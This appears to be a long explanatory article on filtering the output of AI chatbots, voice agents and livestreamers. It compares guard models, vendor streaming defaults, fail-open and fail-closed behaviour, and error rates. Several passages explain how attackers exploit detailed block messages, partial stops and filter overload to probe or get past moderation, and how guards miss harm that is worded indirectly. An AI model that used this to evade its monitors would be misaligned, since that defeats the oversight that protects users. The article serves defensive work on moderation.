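Suppose one rule blocks sexual content in a child's voice, with both thresholds at 0.5. A clip that scores 0.9 for a child's voice and 0.1 for sexual content gets through, as a talking toy's ordinary speech should. If the sexual content score rises to 0.7, AudioGuard blocks the clip. An operator can change the rules without retraining either component.

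AudioGuard's thresholds need to be set carefully. With all of them at 0.5, its average accuracy on the team's own three test sets was 86.6%. Accuracy fell to 40.4% with all of them at 0.9, and to 35.8% with all of them at 0.1.

#### The test

The team also built a benchmark, AudioSafetyBench, by using language models to write realistic lines, cloning the voices of public figures, and collecting recordings of dangerous or distressing sounds. The English part has 13,535 items. The subset for judging content contains 4,275 unsafe items and 4,275 harmless ones chosen to be difficult, such as news reports and safety training that mention alarming subjects. The team also translated 1,350 items into 16 other languages. Three people checked the items, and the team kept only those on which all three agreed.

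The table shows the accuracy of AudioGuard and two commercial audio-language models, Google's Gemini 3 and OpenAI's GPT-Audio, which the team instructed to act as filters. An answer counts as correct only if it is right about both the sound and the content. ElevenLabs sells voice synthesis and cloning.

| Test | AudioGuard | Gemini 3 | GPT-Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 83.2% | 35.7% | 28.9% |
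| Other sounds | 87.6% | 74.9% | 72.0% |
| Attacks using ElevenLabs voices | 89.0% | 73.2% | 40.0% |
| Average, including four outside test sets | 87.1% | 74.0% | 67.2% |
| Average time per clip | 1.42 s | 3.25 s | 2.54 s |

The large gap on speech comes almost entirely from recognising voices. On judging content alone, AudioGuard got 93.6% right and Gemini 3 got 93.4%. But to get full marks, a model also had to say whether the speaker was a child or name the public figure whose voice it was. SoundGuard was trained specifically for this, unlike the commercial models. Their makers may have trained them to avoid it, since OpenAI's GPT-4o system card lists identifying speakers as a risk.

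The ability to recognise 6,000 public figures is valuable for a service that accepts uploaded voices, but much less useful for an AI character with one licensed voice. AudioGuard was also no better than Gemini 3 at judging that character's words.

The results also can't show how often a transcript filter would fail in ordinary use, because when the team chose unsafe items, it dropped those that standard transcript moderation had caught. This made the test harder but removed the cases in which reading the words is enough.

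Under the scoring rule, AudioGuard's combined accuracy cannot be higher than its accuracy on sound alone, but the paper reports 89.0% combined and 79.0% for sound on the ElevenLabs clips. At least one of these numbers must be wrong or come from a different calculation, so the exact size of AudioGuard's lead is uncertain.

#### Noise, errors and other languages

The team tested how well TextGuard handles transcription errors. They converted training text to speech and back to text, so the model learned from transcripts with realistic mistakes. This raised accuracy on the content of the speech test from 90.2% to 93.6%. A guard trained only on clean text might therefore lose a few percentage points of accuracy on transcripts, and an operator could recover some of them with similar training.

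Background noise and overlapping sounds reduced AudioGuard's combined accuracy on speech from 83.2% to 79.3%. Gemini 3 lost only 0.2 points and GPT-Audio 1.5, but both started with far lower accuracy.

Language made a much bigger difference. TextGuard, which was trained only on English examples, had an F1 of 86.2 in English and between 56.2 and 69.2 in the other 16 languages. The training improved its scores in all of them, but an operator with a Hindi-speaking audience would still get a far weaker filter than one with an English-speaking audience.

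#### Is it fast enough?

AudioGuard took 1.42 seconds and Gemini 3 took 3.25, but Kang and colleagues measured the two times differently. They ran AudioGuard on their own graphics chip and reached the commercial models over the internet, so the commercial models' times include network delay and any queue on the provider's servers. AudioGuard returned an answer sooner in this set-up, but it may not need less computation.

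The time also starts only when a clip is complete. In the negotiation test, the voice agents had between 0.9 and 1.6 seconds to spare in a typical answer, so AudioGuard would use most or all of that even without the time needed to collect speech. An AI livestreamer with a broadcast delay of several seconds could easily use AudioGuard.

A telephone agent could instead run only the parts it needs. A text-first agent already has the words, so it can skip transcription. It could run a fast text guard before the synthesiser and SoundGuard on the audio a moment later, since a synthesiser with a fixed voice is unlikely to produce gunfire or imitate a celebrity.

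### What OpenAI's services check

According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-Live, automated checks examine what both the user and the model say during the conversation. If they detect something potentially unsafe, the system can steer or interrupt the reply, or end the call in more serious cases. OpenAI aims to match the protection in its text products, but it gives no recall, false positive rate or delay for the checks, so outsiders can't tell whether it has succeeded.

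The safety scores in the card measure the model's replies, not the filter's verdicts. On difficult prompts based on real users' speech, GPT-Live-1 scored 0.97 for handling illicit behaviour, up from 0.74 for Advanced Voice Mode. The self-harm score rose from 0.89 to 0.96. The emotional reliance score fell from 0.88 to 0.82, though the change was not statistically significant. OpenAI chose prompts that its older voice models had handled badly, so these scores are weak evidence of how often GPT-Live goes wrong in ordinary conversations.

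GPT-Live passes harder questions to a model such as GPT-5.5, which has its own safeguards, and then brings the result back into the conversation. A text filter could check that result before GPT-Live received it. But GPT-Live still determines how it is spoken, so the operator would also need to check the speech to know what the user heard.

OpenAI also provides some screening for developers who build their own voice products. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026), which introduced the speech-to-speech model GPT-Realtime-2, says that classifiers monitor sessions and can halt conversations that break OpenAI's content rules. It also points developers to a toolkit for adding their own checks. A toy maker would probably need them, because OpenAI has no reason to make a general service halt a conversation about knives that would be fine between adults.

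Some of these added checks cover only the user's half of the conversation. LiteLLM is software that connects applications to models from different companies, and its *Realtime API Guardrails* describes a mode that transcribes the user's turn and checks it before the model can answer. If the turn fails the check, the user hears a spoken warning instead. LiteLLM has to turn off the model's automatic replies, because otherwise the model could answer before the check finished.

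This mode leaves the model's own speech unchecked. It could stop a caller who openly asks for something forbidden, but not an offensive answer to an innocent question. It also relies on the user's turn having a clear end, so it suits a full-duplex model poorly, because such a model may start talking before the user has finished.

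## What should happen when the filter flags something?

When a filter flags part of a reply, the software around it can replace the words, stop the reply, remove text from the screen, have the model try again or bring in a person. Which of these it can do depends mainly on whether the audience has already heard or read the words.

If the service checks each piece before releasing it, it still holds the flagged piece, and the audience never receives it. If it checks only after release, the audience may already have received some of the harmful text.

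### Replacing the words

A service that hasn't yet sent the text can replace the flagged part. Databricks' *Configure guardrails for Unity AI Gateway endpoints* describes a filter that replaces an email address with a placeholder and leaves the rest of the message alone, so the reader loses very little. Drupal's *Sensitive Content Stream Filter* describes a version for streaming text. The software starts holding text when it finds a marker that opens a sensitive passage. When it finds the closing marker, it sends a replacement message and resumes streaming. If the passage grows beyond 8,192 bytes, or roughly 1,400 English words, it sends the replacement without waiting for the closing marker.

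Replacing words requires a small delay even if the filter is very fast. A model may split an access key across two pieces of output, and neither half looks like a key by itself. *ADR-088* (2026), a design document from the software company Netresearch, concludes that a service can't send a character until enough of the following text has arrived to rule out that the character is part of a key.

Neuro-sama says "filtered" in place of blocked material, which most AI systems leave out silently. Viewers notice at once, and on a comedy stream the interruption can be funny. The software has to make the replacement in the stream's subtitles as well as in the speech. Vedal can switch off any of the filters.

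People who are provoking the character learn from hearing "filtered" that they got it to write something forbidden, which may encourage them. But most of them want a clip of the character saying it, and they don't get one. A bank's voice agent that said "filtered" would only worry its callers, so a phrase such as "Let me put that another way" would work better.

An attacker can learn much more from a detailed error message than from a general one. Kong makes software that sits between applications and AI models, and an example message in its *AI Azure Content Safety Policy* lists the category as violence, the severity as 4 and the threshold as 2. Someone who tried many versions of a request could use those numbers to see which changes lowered the score. Detailed messages are off unless developers turn them on. Developers need the details to investigate wrongful blocks, but they can keep them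 in a log and show the public a general message. But a general message doesn't help a user with an innocent question work out how to rephrase it.

### Stopping in the middle

If the start of the reply has already gone out, the service can stop there. A reader then sees an unfinished answer, and a listener hears the voice break off. This can happen even when the filter checks each part before release, because it passes the opening before the model has generated the rest.

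Stopping a reply early can make it worse. A chatbot might repeat a myth about vaccines to correct it, and a filter that stops it too soon leaves the audience with only the myth. Checking whole sentences doesn't solve this, because the correction is often in the next sentence.

A voice agent also needs something to say after the filter stops its reply. OpenAI's *Guide* to its voice agent toolkit explains that a flag produces an event, which can interrupt the reply, but does not raise an error. The developer can use the event to play an apology.

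The developer may also have to stop the audio. A model often generates speech faster than it plays, so several seconds of audio can be waiting when the filter raises a flag. According to OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents*, one of the toolkit's two main connection types clears this audio automatically, but with the other the developer has to stop playback.

When the filter stops a reply partway, an attacker learns roughly which words set it off and keeps everything before them. Checking the text in smaller pieces lets less of it out, but also shows the attacker more precisely where the problem was.

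### Taking back text from the screen

A chat app can also delete text that it has already displayed. In January 2025, newspapers reported that the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek did this to answers on politically sensitive subjects. Users saw it begin to answer a question, for instance about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, and then the app erased the text and showed a short refusal.

Deletion is very noticeable, and ordinary users can tell that the company didn't want them to read something. An attacker learns that the model will answer and that only a separate filter blocks it. Anyone who records the screen keeps the answer. Deletion can still protect someone who wasn't seeking harmful content, such as a child who had not yet reached the harmful passage.

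The app has to delete flagged text itself, because a server can't pull back text it has sent. Microsoft's *Content streaming* covers Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for renting OpenAI's models. It strongly recommends that developers who release text before checking it add controls, such as removing flagged text. The filter helps by sending the character positions of each stretch of text it has checked.

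In one of Microsoft's sample exchanges, the user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude" and the model starts to recite them. By the time the filter flags the song as protected material, it has checked a stretch of 991 characters, or about 165 words, and the service has already sent all of it.

### Trying again

The service can discard the flagged part and have the model rewrite it instead of ending the reply. In Yu and colleagues' sentence-by-sentence design, a flag can lead to either a revision or a block. If the service hasn't yet sent the sentence to the user, the user notices only a short pause while the model writes a new one and the filter checks it. Researchers have also tested Qwen's streaming guard with a system that goes back to an earlier point in the reply.

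A voice agent may have to correct itself aloud. OpenAI lets developers attach an explanation to each filter in its voice toolkit. When a filter flags something, the software passes the explanation to the model so that the model can correct its behaviour. The listener hears the agent break off and start again differently.

Each retry is another chance for a harmful reply to get past the filter. Suppose a prompt makes the model write a harmful reply half the time, and the filter catches 90% of those. If the service stops after one flag, 5% of requests end with a harmful reply. If it retries until a reply passes, the figure rises to about 9%, assuming the attempts are independent and the filter never flags a harmless reply. Telling the model what went wrong should reduce this, but the service should probably still limit the number of attempts and have a stock reply ready.

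A service can also leave the current sentence alone and change what the agent says next. LiveKit, which makes software for voice agents, describes an "observer" that sends a transcript of the user's words to a second language model while the conversation continues. This model can be slower and more capable than the one talking to the user. If it finds a problem, the observer adds an instruction to the agent's context. The caller hears no interruption and an attacker gets no obvious sign of being detected, but the observer can't stop what the agent is already saying.

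### Passing the conversation to a person

Handing the conversation to a person helps when no stock reply fits, such as when a caller talks about suicide. The caller notices a wait and then a new voice. Somebody has to be on duty, so a handover won't work for the Chinese shopping hosts that run while the staff are asleep. People are much slower than filters, so the software has to hold or stop the reply first.

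OpenAI suggests that an agent pause before actions such as cancellations and edits until a person approves or rejects them. This is more practical than having a person approve every sentence, because callers will probably accept a longer wait for a refund than for an ordinary answer. An attacker who learns what triggers a handover to staff could waste their time by triggering it repeatedly.

### What the main services do by default

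Azure OpenAI checks text before releasing it unless the developer changes the setting. Amazon Bedrock, a service from Amazon Web Services (AWS) for renting models, does the same, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*. Microsoft and AWS both call releasing text before checking it "asynchronous". OpenAI's voice toolkit releases output before checking it. NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's toolkit for adding filters to language models, does too once the developer turns on streaming with output checks, according to NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*.

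| Product and mode | Default? | Piece checked | What can get out before a block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure OpenAI, standard | Yes | A buffer of text | Earlier pieces that passed |
| Azure OpenAI, asynchronous | No | Varies, but the flag comes within about 1,000 characters | About 170 words |
| Amazon Bedrock, synchronous | Yes | One or more chunks | Earlier pieces that passed |
| Amazon Bedrock, asynchronous | No | Chunks, in the background | Everything sent before the check finishes |
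| NeMo Guardrails, early release | Yes | 200 new tokens and the previous 50 | About 150 words |
| NeMo Guardrails, no early release | No | 200 new tokens and the previous 50 | Earlier pieces that passed |
| OpenAI voice agents | Yes | 100 characters of transcript | Up to about 17 words |

For agents built on Bedrock, the default in AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* is to check the text every 50 characters, or about eight words. Longer intervals need fewer checks but deliver the text in larger chunks.

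NVIDIA's default, early release, is hard to justify for a public service. In the sequence NVIDIA describes, the software collects 200 tokens before releasing any, with or without early release, which takes four seconds at 50 tokens a second. Early release therefore saves only the time the check takes, which would be 36 ms for a guard as fast as SentGuard. It saves more if the developer uses a slow language model as the checker, but the user may still see 150 harmful words.

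The 50-token overlap helps the filter recognise a harmful sentence that crosses from one piece into the next, but by then the user already has the first half. For maximum safety, NVIDIA suggests pieces of 300 tokens with early release off. At 50 tokens a second, the first piece would take six seconds to write, which is too slow for a voice agent. Smaller pieces would shorten the wait, but the developer would have to pay for more checks.

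Microsoft recommends the standard mode for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries, and the asynchronous mode for uses such as internal development tools and creative writing. When Microsoft (2023) introduced asynchronous filtering, customers had to apply to use it, but now any customer can turn it on. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a troubleshooting page for developers, lists it as a fix for text that arrives slowly and in large chunks. Some developers may therefore weaken a safety check just to make text appear more smoothly.

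AWS doesn't support masking sensitive information in asynchronous mode, because the user may receive the information before the scan finishes.

Products that claim to support streaming differ in when they check replies. LiteLLM's *OpenAI Moderation* describes a filter that "fully supports streaming responses" but collects and checks the entire reply before sending any of it. Portkey's *Handle streaming output guardrails for client-side decisions* describes streaming the whole reply first, then checking it and leaving the developer's application to act on the result. Databricks does not stream replies if the developer has set up an output filter. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking*, which covers a separate toolkit for text, describes waiting for all checks as the default and warns that violations may briefly appear when replies are streamed.

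### How many words get out before a stop?

Suppose a model writes 50 tokens a second, which is about 37 words or 225 characters. The service releases the text before checking it and runs a check every 100 characters, or about 17 words, since an English word averages about six characters with its space. Microsoft estimates that its filters add roughly 50 to 100 ms at each point where they check, so assume 100 ms.

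In the worst case, the harmful passage starts just after a check. The model writes 100 characters in the 0.44 seconds before the next check, and another 22 while the filter runs. The stream stops 0.54 seconds after the passage began, with about 20 words of it already on the screen.

At a typical reading speed of 240 words a minute, a user could read only two of the 20 words before the output stops. If the app then removes the text, the user may have seen almost none of it, but if the text stays on screen, the user can read all of it in five seconds.

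For speech, the result depends on how far the transcript runs ahead of the voice. At 150 words a minute, the agent says 2.5 words a second.

| What happens | Words that reach the audience |
|---|---|
| Text stays on the screen | 20 |
| The app removes the text immediately | About 2, or 20 in a screen recording |
| The transcript appears at 37 words a second | 1 or 2 spoken |
| The transcript appears only as fast as the voice | About 17 spoken |

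When the transcript is produced faster than the voice speaks it, the listener can hear only the opening of the reply before the filter checks it. If the harmful passage started at the fiftieth word, the filter would have checked it within two seconds, while the voice would take 20 seconds to reach it. OpenAI expects its voice filter to work this way and writes that it can often stop unsafe output before the user hears it. If a full-duplex model produces words no faster than it speaks them, the listener would hear the whole piece, which takes nearly seven seconds to say.

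These figures apply only if the filter recognises the harm at the first check that includes it. Each missed check would add as many as 17 more words.

### When the filter doesn't answer

If a guard model crashes, loses its connection or takes too long, the service has to either "fail open" (send the text unchecked) or "fail closed" (block it).

Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* says that if Azure OpenAI's filter is down or can't finish in time, the request still completes without filtering. The response looks successful except for an error message in the filter's results, which Microsoft advises developers to check for. Google's cloud service also skips its filter, Model Armor, when the filter is unreachable or has an error. Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* says this can occasionally expose unscreened prompts or replies. Permission and quota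 problems still produce an error if the developer has set the filter to block.

Databricks fails closed, meaning that it blocks the request if the guard fails, times out or returns an answer that the software can't read. It allows up to 30 seconds for each guard, split between two attempts, so a user could wait half a minute before receiving an error, which would be far too long on a telephone call. Databricks also has a test mode that records the guard's verdicts without enforcing them. In this mode, a failure lets the text through silently.

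The best argument for failing open is that most unchecked text is harmless. Suppose a reply needs 16 checks and each has an independent 0.1% chance of timing out. About 1.6% of replies would then have a failed check. Failing closed would interrupt all of these replies, while failing open would send each of them with about a sentence unchecked. On a service where harmful replies are rare, hardly any of those sentences would be harmful.

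But failures tend to happen together. *Streaming and flow control*, by Akka, which sells software for AI agents, argues that a filter that fails open stops working under the same load that makes it important. A surge of viewers trying to provoke an AI livestreamer could overload its filter, and everything the streamer said would then go out unchecked. Failing open is also easy to overlook, as the missing filter on "Nothing, Forever" was, whereas failing closed draws complaints that reveal the problem.

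For a livestreamer or a toy, failing closed makes more sense, because a few seconds of stalling do little harm. The character can fill the time with a stock line while the software tries again. The operator can also keep a backup guard ready. Databricks allows this for its own guards, switching to a second model if the main one is overloaded or returns a server error. The case for failing open is stronger when silence could be dangerous, for instance on a line that gives safety advice in an emergency.

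If a service releases text before checking it, failing closed means stopping a reply when its check is late. Azure's asynchronous filter reports how much of the text it has finished checking. An app could compare that amount with how much text is on the screen and pause the display if the gap grew too large, even if the filter had not flagged anything.

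## How often do guard models miss or wrongly block in ordinary use?

A guard model that always responds in time still makes mistakes, even when nobody is trying to fool it. In tests from 2026, some of the best guards missed about one harmful text in ten and wrongly flagged about one harmless text in seven. Test sets contain many borderline examples, so a guard should make fewer mistakes in ordinary conversation. But harmful text is much rarer there, so most of the guard's flags may be false alarms.

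### Comparing guards on English replies

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* compares guards on seven sets of English replies. Qwen's largest ordinary guard had an average F1 of 83.9 and its streaming version had 81.1, compared with 79.9 for WildGuard, from the research institute Ai2, and 67.5 for Meta's Llama Guard 4.

Qwen's team ran this comparison, and two of its choices favoured Qwen3Guard. On each test set, the team counted "controversial" labels as either safe or unsafe, whichever gave the higher score, but an operator has to pick one setting in advance. Choosing the better setting for each set made little difference on replies, where the stricter setting alone averages 83.6. On English prompts, however, the average falls from 90.0 to about 86 with either setting alone, below the 87.0 of a rival called PolyGuard. The team also compiled one of the seven reply sets, and without it Qwen3Guard's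 lead over WildGuard shrinks from 4.0 points to 2.5.

Independent researchers in Saudi Arabia tested 18 guards in August 2026. For *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected harmful and harmless prompts in English and Chinese and had four language models answer them. To get more harmful replies, they included two models whose tendency to refuse had been removed. Three other language models labelled each reply by majority vote. The table compares the English results with Qwen's.

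| Guard | F1 in Qwen's tests | F1 in *TRACE* |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma, 9 billion parameters | 62.2 | 55.1 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 67.5 | 64.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 70.7 | 64.7 |
| PolyGuard | 74.0 | 82.8 |
| WildGuard | 79.9 | 68.1 |
| Qwen3Guard, largest ordinary version | 83.9 | 82.1 |
| YuFeng-XGuard, largest version | Not tested | 85.2 |

Qwen3Guard did well in both languages, but WildGuard and PolyGuard swapped ranks from one language to the other. Across the two languages combined, YuFeng-XGuard, another Alibaba guard, missed 10.6% of the harmful replies and wrongly flagged 14.8% of the safe ones.

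Some of the prompts in *TRACE* contain deliberate attacks, so it is not a pure test of ordinary use. It may also favour YuFeng-XGuard, because several of that guard's developers helped build the dataset that supplied the harmful prompts.

An average F1 score also doesn't show whether a guard's mistakes are misses or wrongful blocks. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) reports the two separately for four guards, using about 1,200 English items from six public datasets. Half the items were harmful, and most were prompts or statements rather than AI replies.

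| System | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma | 3.8% | 50.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4.8% | 34.5% |
| WildGuard | 13.1% | 10.9% |
| Aegis | 18.7% | 16.7% |
| Average of six general-purpose language models | 32.9% | 18.2% |

ShieldGemma missed half the harmful items, partly because its policy covers only four kinds of harm. WildGuard beat Aegis on both measures, though each had an advantage on one dataset that overlapped with its training data. The general-purpose models flagged far more harmless text than any of the guards did. A small Llama model flagged the most, at 85%, so an operator can't assume that any cheap chatbot will work as a filter.

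*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) gives a different ranking for prompts and replies combined. The paper's own model, LLaDA-Guard, scored 84.9, WildGuard 84.8 and Qwen3Guard 82.8. The order of the leading guards depends on the test, but Llama Guard and ShieldGemma trail in most tests because they miss so much.

### Other languages

A guard model that works well in English can perform far worse in another language. On RTP-LX, a multilingual set of toxic prompts, Qwen's team measured an F1 of 93.9 for WildGuard in English and 17.3 in Arabic. If all of its flags were correct, WildGuard caught nearly nine in ten toxic prompts in English and about one in ten in Arabic. The gap was smaller on a set of replies, where WildGuard scored 74.5 in English and 44.4 in Arabic.

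A guard model's English score doesn't predict how much worse it will do in other languages. NVIDIA's NemoGuard had the highest English score on RTP-LX, at 95.4, but scored only 21.1 in Arabic. Qwen's largest guard scored 92.1 in English and 88.4 in Arabic, and averaged 83.9 across 30 less widely tested languages. The Qwen team had translated its training examples into 15 additional languages, which probably helped.

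Some test sets exist in two languages, which makes it easier to isolate the effect of translation. WildGuard's F1 on the BeaverTails replies fell from 84.4 in English to 75.4 in Chinese. But in *TRACE*, 17 of 18 guards did better on Chinese replies than on English ones. The English and Chinese parts of *TRACE* use different prompts, so the Chinese replies may have been easier to judge.

### Different ideas of what is harmful

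Qwen's Chinese tests also include its own set of politically sensitive replies, on which WildGuard scored 17.7 and Qwen3Guard 90.4. The gap is probably due to policy, because Qwen trained its guard to apply rules that include a category for false claims about governments, historical events and public figures. Language explains little of the gap, since WildGuard scored between 69.8 and 83.2 on the three translated sets.

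English test sets also apply different policies. WildGuard scores 89.4 on the Aegis prompts, which follow a strict policy, and 72.1 on OpenAI's more permissive set. *ExpGuard* (2026), a paper on guards for finance, medicine and law, found that WildGuard flagged 30.6% of the harmless prompts in OpenAI's set. It flagged only 1.2% of those in XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, so an operator who tested it only on XSTest would think it rarely over-blocks.

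Qwen's team added the "controversial" label to deal with this problem. It split its training data in two and trained a strict model and a lenient model on each half by changing the proportions of safe and unsafe examples. Each pair of models then labelled the other half, and the team marked an example "controversial" when the two gave different labels.

With this label, the middle-sized guard's F1 on OpenAI's prompts rose from 70.2 to 80.2 in the lenient setting. On the Aegis prompts, it rose from 86.1 to 90.9 in the strict setting. The improvement on most reply sets was two points or less, so the label matters less for an output filter than for a prompt filter. The label also gives an operator only two policies. The operator of a crime game might want to allow threats but block slurs, and a single setting for all controversial material can't do that.

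Guards therefore often disagree about the same text. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two systems agree as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge had a kappa of 0.60. Llama Guard agreed less with each of them than they did with each other. Its categories come from Meta's usage policy, which emphasizes privacy and intellectual property.

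An operator could catch more kinds of harm by combining two guards that disagree. But if the service blocks everything either guard flags, it also blocks whatever either one flags by mistake.

### What Twitch's chat filter misses

Twitch offers streamers AutoMod, a tool that uses machine learning to screen viewers' chat messages. Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) audited it in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, using more than 107,000 comments from four research datasets.

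The team created private channels so nobody else would see the messages. One program posted the comments, a second recorded the ones that appeared in the chat, and a third recorded the ones AutoMod held back and the reason it gave. The team turned on four filters at maximum strength: disability, misogyny, race and religion, and sexuality and gender. Counting follow-up experiments, it sent about 300,000 messages between December 2024 and January 2025. Twitch kept banning the programs' accounts, so the team had to create 30.

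| Dataset | Contents | Hateful messages missed | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBIC | Real online comments | 81% | 9% |
| DynaHate | Comments written to fool hate speech classifiers | 59% | 41% |
| ToxiGen | Machine-written comments, mostly without slurs | 93% | 2% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | Real comments that imply hatred | 94% | 3% |
| All four | | 78% | 16% |

The SBIC result is hard to attribute to differences of opinion about what is hateful, because the team counted a comment as hateful only if it had the highest possible offensiveness score.

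AutoMod relied heavily on slurs to detect hateful messages. The researchers took 110 offensive, slur-free messages that it had missed and replaced each group's neutral name with a slur for that group. AutoMod then blocked all 110. In the original tests, about 90% of the hateful messages it missed contained no profanity.

This reliance also led AutoMod to block harmless messages. The team chose 20 sensitive words and phrases and had GPT-4o use them in educational or empowering sentences, which Twitch's rules allow. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these sentences at a moderate setting and 98.5% at the maximum.

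Shukla and colleagues gave Twitch's guidelines, without any examples, to seven language models that were already openly available. The models caught between 72% and 86% of the hateful messages in a comparison where AutoMod caught 24%. According to the paper, a separate 2025 study by Hartmann and colleagues found that commercial moderation services, including OpenAI's, had similar weaknesses, tending to miss implied hatred and block educational uses.

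The audit tested AutoMod only on English chat messages, and Twitch may have improved it since. The team did not test the other tools Twitch uses to check a broadcast's video and sound. Still, if the operator of an AI livestreamer relies on AutoMod to screen the chat, most hateful messages without slurs will reach the language model.

An output filter that relied as heavily on slurs would probably do even worse. Developers train chatbots to avoid slurs, so an AI character's offensive remarks are more likely to resemble Neuro-sama's remark about the Holocaust, which contained none.

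### Irony, quotation, fiction and long conversations

Newer guards handle context better than AutoMod, but a text's wording still affects their verdicts more than it should. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, measured this with 647 harmful requests, each written in indirect, direct and blunt versions with the same intent. Karne set every guard to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from real chatbot conversations.

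| Guard | Indirect | Direct | Blunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 77% | 94% |
| Qwen3Guard, largest version | 40% | 89% | 99% |
| WildGuard | 54% | 88% | 99% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 120 billion parameters | 59% | 74% | 76% |

A further experiment suggests that Qwen3Guard treats blunt wording itself as a sign of harm. Without changing the text of indirect requests that a chatbot had answered, Karne shifted the guard's activations in the direction that blunt wording normally shifts them. The share that the guard flagged rose from 26% to 100%. Training the guard on all three versions of each request, and on similar sets of harmless ones, raised its recall on such requests from 24% to 89%.

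These were users' prompts, so the exact rates don't apply to replies. But the results suggest that a guard could catch a crude insult from a game character and miss a politely worded one.

**Irony.** Few studies directly measure how guard models handle irony. A guard that relies on wording could plausibly flag a mock insult between friends and miss contempt phrased as praise. The nearest large measurement is AutoMod's 94% miss rate on implied hatred, but implied hatred is not always ironic, and AutoMod is much weaker than a modern guard.

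**Quotation.** *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) deals with the difference between using a hateful phrase and mentioning it. Someone who says they deleted an insulting comment may quote the insult, and a classifier that reacts to the quoted words will block their message. The paper found that teaching systems the distinction helped. This problem comes up constantly on livestreams, where AI characters often read a viewer's message aloud before answering it. Blocking is sometimes still correct there, because a clip of the character reading a slur aloud would look bad even if the character disapproved of the message.

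Single trigger words can have a similar effect. *Safety Reconstructed* tested guards on harmless prompts containing words that often appear in attempts to override a model's instructions. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were more likely to flag prompts that contained more of these words, while LLaDA-Guard flagged none of the prompts.

**Role-play and fiction.** A guard may apply its policy correctly and still block content the operator wants to allow. Qwen's policy puts depictions of violence in the same category as instructions for committing it, so a villain's description of a sword fight could trigger the guard. A guard can also pass fiction it should block. Wu and colleagues describe a case in which gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI's open guard model, passed crude and sexually suggestive text because it classed the surrounding comic story as harmless humour. This single example doesn't show how often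 fiction causes such misses.

**Meaning built up over several turns.** Shukla and colleagues tested whether earlier messages affected AutoMod's verdicts. They sent 100 hateful messages, and AutoMod blocked 35. When they resent them with 100 harmless messages in between, it blocked the same 35. Changing the order made no difference either, so AutoMod appears to judge each message separately.

The messages came from unrelated comments, so this test could not measure how often a series of harmless remarks is harmful as a whole. Hu's comparison also used single-turn items, and the US PIRG Education Fund's toy tests measured whole products rather than their filters. The error rate of guards in long conversations is therefore still largely unknown.

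### When harmful speech is rare

About half the examples in most test sets are harmful, but a well-behaved AI character may say something harmful only once in a thousand utterances. Suppose an AI livestreamer speaks every six seconds for ten hours, producing 6,000 utterances, six of them harmful. Suppose also that the filter catches 90% of harmful utterances and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones.

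- It catches 6 × 0.9 = 5.4 harmful utterances on average and misses 0.6.
- It wrongly flags 5,994 × 0.01 = about 60 harmless ones.
- It raises 65.4 flags in total, of which 5.4, or about 8%, are correct.

The audience would hear a mistaken interruption about every ten minutes. That might suit a comedy stream, but it would soon annoy people on a phone call or in a serious game scene.

One miss is enough to produce a damaging clip. If the filter has an independent 10% chance of missing each of the six harmful utterances, it misses an average of 0.6 per show, and the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%. An operator who ran such a show every day could expect about four misses a week.

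#### Are these error rates realistic?

Karne's results suggest that a recall of about 90% with 1% false positives is realistic for plainly worded harm. Qwen3Guard's recall for indirectly worded harm was 40%, so it would have missed 3.6 of the six utterances.

*ExpGuard* reports much worse results for replies in five public test sets. When false positives were limited to 1%, the best guard caught an average of only 32% of the harmful replies. The tests did not include Qwen3Guard. The table applies the paper's WildGuard results to the ten-hour show.

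| WildGuard's setting | False positive rate | Recall | False alarms | Harmful utterances caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very lenient | 1% | 28.6% | 60 | 1.7 | 4.3 |
| Lenient | 5% | 57.9% | 300 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Default | 13.5% | 75.7% | 809 | 4.5 | 1.5 |

The default setting would interrupt the show 81 times an hour, making it unwatchable. A real show should have fewer false alarms, because the harmless replies in public test sets often discuss dangerous subjects, while a livestreamer mostly chats about games. Karne's harmless prompts are closer to everyday conversation, but they are messages people type to a chatbot, not lines spoken by an AI character. The true rates for a particular character probably lie between the two sets of results.

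#### Choosing a threshold

Lowering a guard's threshold catches more harm but also causes more false alarms. Hu compares systems by their expected cost per item:

cost = (1 − p) × false positive rate + p × k × miss rate

Here p is the share of items that are harmful, and k is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. The formula can help an operator choose between two guards or between two thresholds for one guard.

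With the error rates from Hu's test, Llama Guard 3 would raise about 288 false alarms in the ten-hour show and miss 2.1 harmful utterances. WildGuard would raise 785 and miss 0.7. WildGuard would stop about 1.4 more harmful utterances but interrupt the show nearly 500 more times, so it would be the better choice only if a miss were at least 350 times as bad as a false alarm. On Hu's test set, where half the items were harmful, WildGuard would be better as long as a miss was at least 0.35 times as bad as a false alarm.

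A ratio of 350 could make sense for some products. The operator of an AI livestreamer may well accept hundreds of needless interruptions to avoid losing the channel for two weeks over one remark. The makers of a children's toy might accept them too. The ratio is harder to justify for an agent that books appointments, because callers may hang up after a needless interruption and a serious miss is less likely.

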